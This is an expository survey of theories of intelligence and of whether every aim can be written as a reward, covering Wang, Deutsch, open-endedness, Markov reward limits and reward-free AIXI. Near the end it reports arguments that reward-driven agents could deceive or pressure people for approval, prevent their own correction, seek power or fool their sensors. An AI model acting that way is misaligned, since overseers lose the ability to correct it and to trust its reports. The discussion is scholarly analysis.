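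### Too little knowledge and too little time

Pei Wang makes limited resources, which Legg and Hutter left out, central to his definition of intelligence. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines it as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has finite processing power, and new tasks on any subject can arrive at any moment with time limits.

Wang contrasts intelligence with instinct, a fixed ability that experience doesn't change. Instinct is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, and neither works in a completely unpredictable one, so intelligence is most useful in environments between these extremes. AIXI doesn't meet Wang's definition of intelligence because it has unlimited computation. Wang adds that people don't usually consider checking every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem.

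Wang's definition keeps prediction, since by adaptation he means using past experience to predict future situations while using limited resources as efficiently as possible. It depends less on reward, because an adjustment that made sense given the past counts as adaptive even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse. But his book *A General Theory of Intelligence* includes goals, defining intelligence as a system's ability "to achieve its goals" under the same limits. A published reply to his paper, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role.

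Wang says that a view like his "leaves no room for 'superintelligence'". If intelligence is a set of principles, he argues, anyone who builds it deliberately has understood them. The machines may solve some problems better than people, but they will remain comprehensible because they follow the same principles. He would call minds entirely beyond our comprehension "artificial gods", and sees no use in discussing them.

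This argument limits how strange a machine's principles could be, but not how powerful the machine could become. People who understand the principles may still not understand the results. A chess engine's programmers know every rule it follows, but may be unable to explain why it chose a particular move after examining millions of positions.

### Learning causes

Bennett (2023) argues in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* that accurate prediction cannot be what makes a system intelligent, because a lookup table can predict accurately once it has seen every example. He argues that intelligence depends instead on how efficiently a system learns what caused the examples. But he values knowledge of causes because it lets an agent predict the results of its actions and choose those that bring the most reward. His account therefore keeps both prediction and reward, but changes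 what counts as predicting well.

Bennett also replaces Solomonoff's preference for short hypotheses with a preference for weak ones, which fit the examples while ruling out as little as possible. Suppose every animal a child has heard singing at dawn was a robin. "Dawn singers are robins" is shorter than "Dawn singers have feathers and lay eggs", but the second hypothesis is weaker because it allows many more animals. If a blackbird sings at dawn tomorrow, only the weaker hypothesis will still fit. His *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) defines a hypothesis as simpler if its statement is shorter, and weaker if it is compatible with a greater number of complete descriptions.

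Bennett proves that no other preference learns from fewer examples, provided that every task in a given vocabulary is equally likely. He defends this condition by arguing that the environment does not favour some goals over others. But weighting all tasks equally is still a choice of weights, and a mind in our world will meet some tasks far more often than others. His result therefore doesn't fully avoid the problem that Leike and Hutter found in AIXI.

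He also derives an upper limit on intelligence that only a system with an unlimited vocabulary could reach. Because every physical system has a finite vocabulary, he concludes that general AI will be "safer, but more limited" than others have theorised. The limit gives little reassurance, because a system could fall far short of it and still be far more intelligent than humans.

*Systems Explaining Systems* (2026) goes further than Bennett, proposing that brains learn causal connections and that what looks like prediction is a consequence. This could be how brains work, but a causal model consists largely of predictions, and Richens and Everitt showed that adaptable agents need a causal model. Causal learning and prediction are therefore hard to separate in a capable agent, whichever comes first in the brain.

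### Speed of adaptation in place of generality

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) is one of two proposals from that year that make adaptation the goal of AI research. It describes a stage between narrow and general AI in which systems adjust their own parameters, structure and learning methods to each problem. Progress means that people have to choose fewer settings. According to the book itself, developers could cheat on this measure by hiding their choices in constants fixed during training.

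Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, set a higher target in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want systems that can learn to exceed people at anything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure a system by how quickly it acquires new skills.

They accept most of Chollet's definition but object to calling it general and to using people as the benchmark. Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program. In their view, people call him good only because they compare him with other people. A measure of learning speed doesn't depend on that comparison, so it can apply more easily than Chollet's definition to minds far above ours.

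Legg and Hutter define intelligence as average performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as infeasible because no system with finite resources could do well in every such environment, but the definition doesn't require that. Their objection is stronger against anyone who treats a high score as an engineering target, because a system that specialises in protein folding will probably do it better than one that also has to do laundry.

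The proposal to replace generality with speed of adaptation depends on both reward and prediction. It includes only tasks with "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined, so someone still has to decide what counts as success. They expect fast adaptation to come from world models that predict a compact description of what will happen next, instead of every pixel.

### Explanation and its reach

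The physicist David Deutsch argues that predictions can't replace good explanations. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagines an oracle that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. If engineers described a new spaceship to it, the oracle could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but couldn't explain why or how to fix it.

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch says that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. A different goddess with a different grievance would explain winter equally well. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to vary, because changing its details would stop it from accounting for the seasons. It also implies that Australia has summer while Greece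 has winter.

The engineers could ask the oracle about one design after another, but 100 yes-or-no choices give about 10³⁰ designs. With an explanation of the explosion, they would know which few to try. An agent with AIXI's unlimited computation could check every design. Deutsch's example therefore shows that finite minds need more than correct predictions, and every physical mind is finite, however advanced. It doesn't show that explanation could replace prediction, since people also test explanations by the predictions that follow from them, as with the Australian summer.

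A measure of prediction can still miss the understanding that Deutsch values. Two forecasters who give the same probabilities in every situation get the same log score, even if one understands the seasons and the other consults a table. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) similarly calls intelligence "a property of understanding and only incidentally a matter of capability". It identifies compact theories that solve problems with little effort as the hallmark of human intelligence. Solomonoff's prior also favours compactness, but it does not account for effort.

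Deutsch also holds that people are already universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained, given enough time and memory. In his view, an AI might think faster and remember more, but it would not have a different kind of mind. If he is right, Goertzel was wrong to expect minds whose workings our concepts could not capture. The usual picture of many levels of intelligence above ours would also be wrong, except as a description of speed and memory.

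Those differences could still be enormous. A mind that thought a million times faster than a person would do a century of human thinking in under an hour. It could easily meet a performance-based definition of superintelligence, such as Genewein and colleagues'.

According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in December 2025 that the human brain is general in the same sense as a universal computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

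Both claims can be true. A rule that turns 50 yes-or-no inputs into one answer may need a table with about 10¹⁵ entries. Someone with unlimited time and paper could follow the table, but reading it at one entry a second would take over 35 million years. Deutsch could answer that most of these tables contain no pattern, so there is nothing in them to understand. A counterexample would be a pattern that a machine can use but that no person could grasp, even with unlimited time and notes, like the alien distinctions that Pierucci and colleagues consider.

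### Novelty without a fixed objective

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study evolutionary algorithms, argued in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that ambitious objectives can prevent their own achievement. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises why this happens, which is that the steps that lead to a solution may look nothing like it. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to a maze's exit may stay in a dead end beside it, because the real route starts by leading away from the exit. A robot that looks for places it hasn't been will leave the dead end.

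The POET program applies the idea by evolving training environments along with the agents that learn in them. It periodically moves agents to other environments, and some agents eventually solve challenges that they can't learn through direct training. But performance in each environment still guides the search. AIXI would also avoid getting trapped in the maze, because it plans whole routes. Stanley and Lehman's argument is strongest against step-by-step improvement towards a distant goal, which is often all a finite system can do.

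Hughes and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, defined a system as open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items.

Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later item T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

One of their examples is a student who follows another laboratory's papers. In this invented version, her error on paper T is T − t after she has read t papers.

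| Papers she has read | Error on paper 4 | Error on paper 5 | Error on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The errors grow along each row, so what comes later is always more surprising. They shrink down each column, so reading more always improves the observer's predictions. A television showing random noise fails the first test, because once the observer knows the odds, later noise is no harder to predict. A television that someone keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails the second test, because the old channels give no information about the next.

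Both tests measure the observer's prediction error. The system itself need not predict anything or seek any reward, so the definition can apply to biological evolution. The observer also decides which errors count. For instance, the student will probably ignore a paper's font, and Hughes and colleagues treat that choice as her judgement of what is interesting.

The result depends heavily on the observer. An expert can learn from successive versions of the Go program AlphaGo, each of which brings new surprises. An average player eventually can't follow them, and an oracle that knows perfect play finds nothing new.

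Hughes and colleagues suggest that reasonable observers might agree if their predictions all approximated Solomonoff induction. But if a fixed program without randomness generates everything a system produces, even a very inventive system would eventually have almost no surprises left for Solomonoff's predictor, because that predictor's total error is limited. Endless novelty therefore depends on both the system and the observer's limited powers, and it fades as the observer approaches the ideal predictor.

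"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argues that superhuman AI must be open-ended because people accumulate knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, and such an AI has to go beyond what people can do. This is a plausible account of how to build one, but it is less convincing as a requirement, since a finished system could outperform people at a wide range of tasks without continuing to invent.

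Minds far above ours are also a problem for the definition. If people can no longer learn from what a system produces, the system is no longer open-ended for them, although it might still be for itself or for another AI. Hughes and colleagues recognise this, and want designers to build systems that help people keep up. That is a sensible aim for safety, but with people as observers, the definition describes only the superintelligences that we can still follow.

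### One foundation or many

Wang judges definitions of intelligence by four standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Chen applies the same standards but reaches a different answer, preferring his own prediction-based definition to those based on adaptation and learning efficiency. One explanation is that "intelligence" refers to more than one thing.

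*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls that view pluralism. Pluralists think intelligence consists of many capacities, each tied to a particular kind of body and environment, with no common scale. Realists think it is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees. The paper counts AIXI, Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's benchmark as realist, but stresses that many researchers hold positions in between.

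One of their examples is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distances and directions it has walked. An ant that has walked 30 metres east and then 40 north can head straight back to its nest, 50 metres away. The method suits a desert without landmarks but would work badly in a forest. Realists say ants and people solve the same route-finding problem in different ways. Pluralists answer that the problem is the same only under a description that people impose.

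The ant's method shows that good navigation can take different forms. But the ant also has to estimate where an unseen nest is, which is prediction in the broad sense. The variety of mechanisms therefore doesn't rule out defining prediction by its function, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism also has a drawback. If every successful way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, then almost every surviving species is intelligent and the term has little explanatory value. They suggest that pluralists would do better to ask about other properties, such as how efficient a system is in its environment or how dangerous it is to others.

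Pluralists can still accept that a machine might outperform people at every task anyone cares about. Such a machine would rank above people however those tasks were weighted, so the comparison needs no common scale. Pluralists would deny only that being superior in this way means having more of one underlying capacity. If they are right, the search for a foundation of intelligence deeper than prediction and reward would also fail, because intelligence would have no single foundation.

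## 2021 to 2025: whether every aim can be written as a reward

Most theories in this dispute express an agent's goal through a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, defended this choice in 2004 with the reward hypothesis, the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. If the hypothesis is true, the reward framework can describe a superintelligence whatever its aims are, but otherwise it cannot describe agents with certain aims.

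*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines the hypothesis with a definition by John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, who called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together, the two imply that solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

### "Reward is enough"

Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind proposed in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) that perception, language and the other abilities people associate with intelligence arise because they help an agent to maximise reward. This claim is related to the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can express every goal, but it concerns what an agent would have to learn to pursue even one goal.

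Silver and colleagues' first example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels that might steal the nuts. The second is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness. It must tell clean plates from dirty ones, and it does better if it can foresee a mess from a conversation or persuade young children to make less of one. Even a reward of one point per round pebble could lead an agent to study tides, invent quarrying tools and found a company. They therefore think that many different rewards would produce similar abilities.

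An engineer can produce a particular ability by rewarding it directly, for example with a point for each grammatical sentence. Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will also arise when nobody rewards them directly, and perhaps in a more useful form:

- **Perception.** Mistaking a crocodile for a log matters more to a swimmer than to a walker, and turning to look costs time and energy. An agent that maximises reward has to take both into account, while a standard image classifier only minimises its errors on labelled pictures.
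- **Language.** A model that predicts text learns from what people have already written. A negotiator may need words for a grievance that no text mentions, and has to choose them for their effect on the listener.
- **Generalisation.** A fruit-eating animal may meet a new tree every day, sometimes while injured or during a drought. It will go hungry unless it can apply what it learned from earlier trees.

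"Reward is enough" argues that prediction alone is not enough, because it provides no rule for choosing actions. It also argues that imitation is limited, since a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. Its best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that receives no reward until the end of a game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this signal, AlphaZero learned Go openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. The same method worked for chess.

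TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless". This is partly fair. If an environment gives high reward only to agents that use language, it is true by definition that every agent with high reward uses language. The rest of the claim is a conjecture that real learning systems will find such behaviour, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how quickly. A rich environment is not enough, since bacteria share a world with squirrels and have reproduced for billions of years without learning to plan. We can expect reward to produce intelligence only where simpler strategies get less reward and the learner can find better ones.

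*Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) traces the idea to *Homo economicus*, the self-interested calculator of economic theory, and says it overlaps with radical behaviourism, a school of psychology that explained behaviour through past rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues had already pointed out one difference, that their agents can build and use internal states. McGill University's lecture slides *Reward is Enough* suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a possible improvement, which keeps the goals but doesn't require them to be expressed as a number.

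### One number or several

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward could produce knowledge, learning and imitation, but object to representing reward as a single number. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some good compromises never score highest, whatever the weights.

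Suppose a kitchen robot should be both thorough and quiet, and can choose from three policies. The last three columns show each policy's weighted total when thoroughness has a weight of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and quietness has the rest.

| Policy | Thoroughness | Quiet | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrub all night | 10 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Clean gently | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

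One of the extreme policies scores at least 5 whatever the weights, so gentle cleaning never scores highest. A family that cared most about whichever objective did worse would choose gentle cleaning. The family's rule still gives each policy a single number, the lower of its two scores, but that number isn't a weighted sum.

Keeping the objectives separate also helps an agent adapt. If the family has a baby and quiet becomes more important, a robot that has recorded both scores can switch policies at once, while one that has recorded only weighted totals has to learn again. Vamplew and colleagues add that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for several rewards are more general.

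They also argue from biology that no single signal could combine all of an animal's drives. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have many separate drives, and even the appetite for salt involves signals from the tongue, the gut and the blood. An animal must respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days. Their claim goes too far, because a single reward could give hunger more weight the longer an animal goes without food. Still, the evidence shows that animals keep several signals, which makes it doubtful that their minds actually use a single number.

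### A task that no reward on the current state can express

In practice, most reinforcement learning uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the current situation and action, or at most on the situation that follows. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and that Bob learns only from the rewards she gives him. One way to define her task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses it if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one. (Their stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to tie.)

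One of their tasks requires an agent to choose a different action in each of two states. In a simple version, Bob walks through room 1 and then room 2, pressing button A or B in each. Alice wants him to press each button once, in either order. Let a₁ be the reward for pressing A in room 1, b₂ the reward for pressing B in room 2, and so on.

| Room 1 | Room 2 | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
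| A | B | a₁ + b₂ | Yes |
| B | A | b₁ + a₂ | Yes |
| A | A | a₁ + a₂ | No |
| B | B | b₁ + b₂ | No |

The two acceptable totals add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So whatever numbers Alice picks, at least one unacceptable policy will score at least as high as one of the acceptable ones. She could reward either acceptable policy on its own, but she can't make both score higher than the unacceptable ones. Markov rewards also can't express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the agent may choose the direction.

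Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. They also provide an efficient method that finds a reward whenever one exists. Alice can easily solve her problem by adding memory. If Bob's situation in room 2 includes which button he pressed in room 1, she can give him a point for pressing the other one.

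### Five axioms

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that whether the reward hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. Bowling and colleagues take a goal to be a set of preferences between possible histories, including histories that occur only with some probability. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, and the fifth is new.

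| Axiom | What it requires of an agent's aims | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | No gaps in its rankings | A judge who thinks that justice and mercy have no common measure |
| Transitivity | No circles in its rankings | Hardly anyone, on reflection |
| Independence | No reversal when both options gain the same chance of a third history | A firm with a limit on its average energy use |
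| Continuity | No absolute priorities | Someone who would never risk a life for comfort |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step | Anyone who likes variety |

A sensible aim can violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants the highest fares it can get while using no more than 10 units of energy a day on average. Plan A earns 5 a day and uses 10 units. Plan B earns 8 but uses 12, so the firm chooses A. Now suppose that on half of all days, chosen at random, a quiet plan that earns 3 and uses 4 units replaces the chosen plan. A then averages 4 in fares and 7 units of energy, while B averages 5.5 and 8. Both are within the limit, so the firm now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example for constrained goals in general.

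If h is a history and t is a step that comes before it, the fifth axiom lets us write the value of the whole as:

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is the factor from the table. The factor can shrink the difference between two later histories but can't reverse it. Suppose a diner would rather have curry than pasta tomorrow, unless she has curry tonight. Having curry tonight reverses her preference, which breaks the axiom. Alice's preferences break it in the same way. A fuller description of each step, such as "curry for the second night running", makes both sets of preferences fit the axiom.

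The other four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. Each reward is then the increase in utility from the latest step, but calculating it may require a complete memory of everything that has happened. The fifth axiom is therefore more a condition for leaving the past out of the reward than a standard of rationality. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that even an agent whose preferences don't depend on the past may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards.

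A reasonable mind could reject completeness and continuity more easily than the other axioms. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must exclude goals with incomparable values or without a common scale. This would exclude the goals of a superintelligence with gaps in its preferences, of the kind Thornley described.

### When one aim always comes first

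An aim with absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose a medical robot ranks treatments by the patient's chance of survival and uses comfort, scored from 0 to 10, only to break ties. An engineer tries to reproduce this ranking with a single score, W × (chance of survival) + comfort.

If the weight W on survival is one million, a treatment that improves the chance of survival by one in a million gains 1 point. If it also reduces comfort from 10 to 0, it loses 10 points, so the wrong treatment scores higher. A weight of one billion corrects this case but fails for an improvement of one in a billion. Any weight W fails for improvements smaller than 10/W, so no finite weight reproduces the priority.

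More complicated formulas fail too if the chance of survival can take any value between 0 and 1. For each chance, full comfort has to score higher than no comfort, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different chances can't overlap, because a higher chance of survival must always score higher, regardless of comfort. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each chance of survival would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible because, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century, there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

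Both arguments rely on differences that can be arbitrarily small. If the robot measures survival only to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, any weight above 10,000 works. Every physical machine has limited precision, so a large enough weight could make its behaviour match an absolute priority exactly, although the engineer would have to know the precision in advance.

Alexander (2020) argues in *The Archimedean trap* that traditional reinforcement learning probably won't produce general AI, because its rewards are real numbers. Real numbers have the Archimedean property, meaning that any positive amount, however small, exceeds any other if we add it to itself enough times. If a pleasant afternoon has some positive value and a life has a finite value, then enough afternoons outweigh a life. Alexander argues that a general AI should have no trouble with tasks in which no number of lesser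 goods outweighs a greater one.

Alexander's argument shows that real-valued rewards can't state such a task exactly. It is less convincing about what trained systems can do, because a system may learn to follow a strict priority in every case it meets even if its training reward only approximated one. Alexander also suggests two ways to change reinforcement learning to avoid the problem. The medical robot's aim, for instance, can be expressed with pairs of numbers, compared by the first number and then, if those are equal, by the second.

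### Caution, and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied three broad classes of task and found that Markov rewards can't express most tasks in each class. In the first class, tasks have several objectives. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can replace several only if the rule for combining them amounts to a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes giving one objective absolute priority over another, judging a policy by its worst score, and counting how many targets it meets.

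The second class involves risk. Many people would take a guaranteed reward of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent such caution by applying a curve to the total, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that changing the reward for each step can only rescale the total or shift it by a constant, so it can't reproduce such a curve in general.

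Bowling and colleagues give an example that shows why. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, while adding the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1. A sufficiently cautious agent prefers the certain total, so its best choice depends on what it already has. As with Alice's buttons, a reward that can depend on the running total solves the problem.

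Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. One example is "you should always be able to return to the start", which a robot could obey without ever going back. In a known building, an engineer could list the rooms from which the robot can return and penalise it for entering any others. But a door that locks behind the robot in one building may stay unlocked in another, so no single reward ranks the robot's behaviour correctly in every building. Modal tasks matter for safety because a machine that preserves its ability to go back is less likely to do irreversible damage.

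These results concern the ranking of all policies. If the reward only has to make one fixed policy optimal, some Markov reward always can. Skalse and Abate use the stricter test because training rarely finds the best policy in practice, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly. They add that special learning methods already exist for some tasks in each of the three classes.

People can state the aim of each of these tasks precisely, so the limits are a problem for the single-number format far more than for the idea of aims. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) explain this difference by comparing goals with language. A reward is like a sentence, and the preferences it expresses are its meaning. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the preferences, just as two sentences can describe the same event. Abel and Ho list alternatives that can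 express more than Markov rewards, including strict priorities, constraints, good-enough targets, formulas about time and small programs. They expect any account of goals to reduce to preferences of some kind, but consider it an open question which axioms those preferences should obey. Goertzel's idea that a mind may not know its future goals is a deeper challenge, because all these results depend on preferences that already exist.

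### AIXI without reward

If reward is only one way to write down an aim, the theory of AIXI should work without it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that it does. They keep AIXI's predictor, with its universal mixture of environments, and replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories. For a life of fixed length, the agent picks the policy π with the highest value of:

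V(π) = Σ{h} ξ(h given π) · u(h)

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, ξ is the probability that the universal mixture assigns to h under that policy, and u is the utility of h. If u adds up the rewards in the history, the agent is ordinary AIXI. But the observations need not include any rewards. Bob could assign a utility of 1 to every history in which he presses both buttons and 0 to the rest. An agent could also value surprising observations, as in Laurent Orseau's earlier proposal for knowledge-seeking agents.

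Wyeth and Hutter require the utility function to be continuous when an agent lives forever, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t, so step 2 gives 0.5 and step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The condition guarantees a best policy but excludes some natural aims. For example, a utility of 1 if a forest survives forever and 0 if it ever dies is not continuous, because the forest could still die after any number of years.

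They also had to decide how to treat programs that stop producing observations. AIXI can't exclude these in advance, so it assigns some probability to histories that end. Such an ending can be interpreted as the agent's death, or as a point after which the predictor doesn't specify what happens next. Under the second interpretation, a pessimistic agent can assume the worst continuation.

Whether an agent interprets the end of an interaction as death can reverse its decision. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a safe action gives 1 point and a risky one gives 2, but half the time the risky action ends the interaction before giving any points. The first reward counts half, the second a quarter, and so on. No reward is ever lower than 1, so a pessimistic agent that doesn't interpret the end as death assumes a reward of 1 for each missing step.

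| Policy | Value if the end means death | Value if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 |
| Always risky | 0.67 | 1.33 |

Universal AI theory can therefore drop reward and keep prediction, so prediction is the more basic of the two within the theory. Goertzel's doubts about reward signals don't apply to this reward-free version, but it still gives the agent a fixed utility function and doesn't explain how aims might change. Like AIXI, it also depends on the reference machine. And because it still assigns each history a single number as its utility, it can't represent absolute priorities over a continuous range.

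Part of Wyeth and Hutter's motivation is safety. An agent that maximises an external reward may seek power to secure that reward, whatever its makers choose to reward. A utility function that users can specify might avoid this, but an agent that judges histories by what it observes could still deceive itself. If it values seeing a clean kitchen, it could hold a photograph of one in front of its camera.

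### The "Era of Experience"

Silver and Sutton applied the reward view to superhuman agents in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that systems trained mainly on human data can't go far beyond what people know, and that future agents will learn over months or years, mostly from the results of their own actions. Their example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning.

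They want rewards to come from measurable results in the world, not from a person's opinion of a proposed action. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and a tutor from exam results. A user would state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn the relevant measurements into a reward. The user's later feedback would adjust the network. This partly answers the objections to fixed weights, since a network can combine measurements in complicated ways and take the past into account. But the network still produces one number at a time, and somebody has to notice when that number stops reflecting what the user wants.

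Silver and Sutton believe that such adjustments would also make agents safer. If an agent began to use up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Like them, he expects reinforcement learning to produce very powerful AI, but he argues that an agent rewarded for human approval would have reason to deceive or pressure people into giving it. A sufficiently capable agent could also foresee a correction and prevent it. Vamplew and colleagues had warned in 2021 that even if a single reward could produce general AI, the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would make it a bad way to do so. They recommend keeping safety as a separate objective, so that success at the main task can't simply outweigh it.

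## 2022 to 2026: what systems trained by prediction and reward show

In *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, Goertzel complained that scaled-down versions of Hutter's theory had worked only on toy problems. Direct approximations of AIXI have still not become practical systems. But developers have since trained huge neural networks to predict text and then to earn reward, and some of the resulting language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had not managed to prove. Neither side of the dispute had this evidence in 2012.

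### Training by prediction

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is its log score with the sign reversed, so lowering the loss means compressing the text better. Pretraining, the first stage of training, reduces this loss over an enormous collection of text.

The size of each adjustment depends on the size of the error. If a text reads "The road was covered in mud", a network might have given "snow" a probability of 70% and "mud" 20%. The adjustment that lowers the loss fastest raises the network's raw score for "mud" in proportion to 0.8, the amount by which its probability fell short of 1. It lowers the score for every other word in proportion to that word's probability, which was 0.7 for "snow". Over trillions of tokens, such adjustments train a network to do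 much more than reproduce common phrases. When a text contains an unfamiliar multiplication, for example, the network needs some arithmetic to give the correct digits a high probability.

Genewein and colleagues argue that pretraining approximates Solomonoff's predictor. A simpler case shows why it might. Half the coins in a bag have two heads and the rest are fair. A network sees many sequences of tosses, each from one coin, but is never told which kind of coin it was. After a single head, a two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one, so the chance of another head is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6. That forecast has the lowest average loss, so training moves the network towards it, even though nobody programmed in Bayes' rule. If the sequences came from every computable source, in the proportions given by the universal prior, training would move the network towards Solomonoff's predictor in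 the same way. Genewein and colleagues credit Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) with showing that this method could in principle reach that predictor.

To choose an action, AIXI searches through everything it might do later, which takes an impossible amount of computation. Catt and colleagues (2023) designed a version that predicts its own future actions as well as its observations, and these predictions replace much of the search. Genewein and colleagues cite this work and a 2026 paper by Kim and Lee as evidence that the predictor could do most of what AIXI does. A network that compresses internet text well has been trained on an immense range of tasks, from translation to debugging. Genewein and colleagues suggest that adding explicit planning to such a network might produce a general agent.

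But real training data don't follow the universal prior. They contain what people chose to write, so a language model's skill reflects human interests far more than an average over all computable worlds would. Genewein and colleagues call their own arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They also accept that universal AI theory was arguably not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which isn't enough to show an engineer how to build a modern combustion engine. Language models would be stronger evidence for the theory if it had led people to build them. Instead, the theory offers an explanation, partly after the fact, of why a method that engineers developed for other reasons works so well.

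Much of the progress came from computation. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year for a decade, which compounds to a factor of roughly a million. Better methods also reduced the computation needed to match the best image-recognition network of 2012 by about a factor of three each year. Genewein and colleagues stress that brute-force search fails on almost everything except toy problems even when given more computation, so Goertzel's complaint still applies to it.

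### Adding reward

In the second stage, developers give the model tasks and grade its answers. The grade may come from tests that the model's code has to pass, or from another network trained to imitate people's ratings. In a common method, the model tries each task several times, and training makes the tokens in its better attempts more probable. If one attempt in four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempt is 0.75 above the average and each of the others is 0.25 below it, and these differences determine how strongly training encourages or discourages each attempt.

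After reinforcement learning, the model still assigns a probability to every possible next token, but the probabilities no longer have the same meaning. If most people who write about a puzzle give the same wrong answer, a good model assigns that answer a high probability after pretraining alone, because it is usually what comes next in the text. Reinforcement learning moves the probability to the correct answer, which makes the model better at the puzzle but worse at forecasting what people write.

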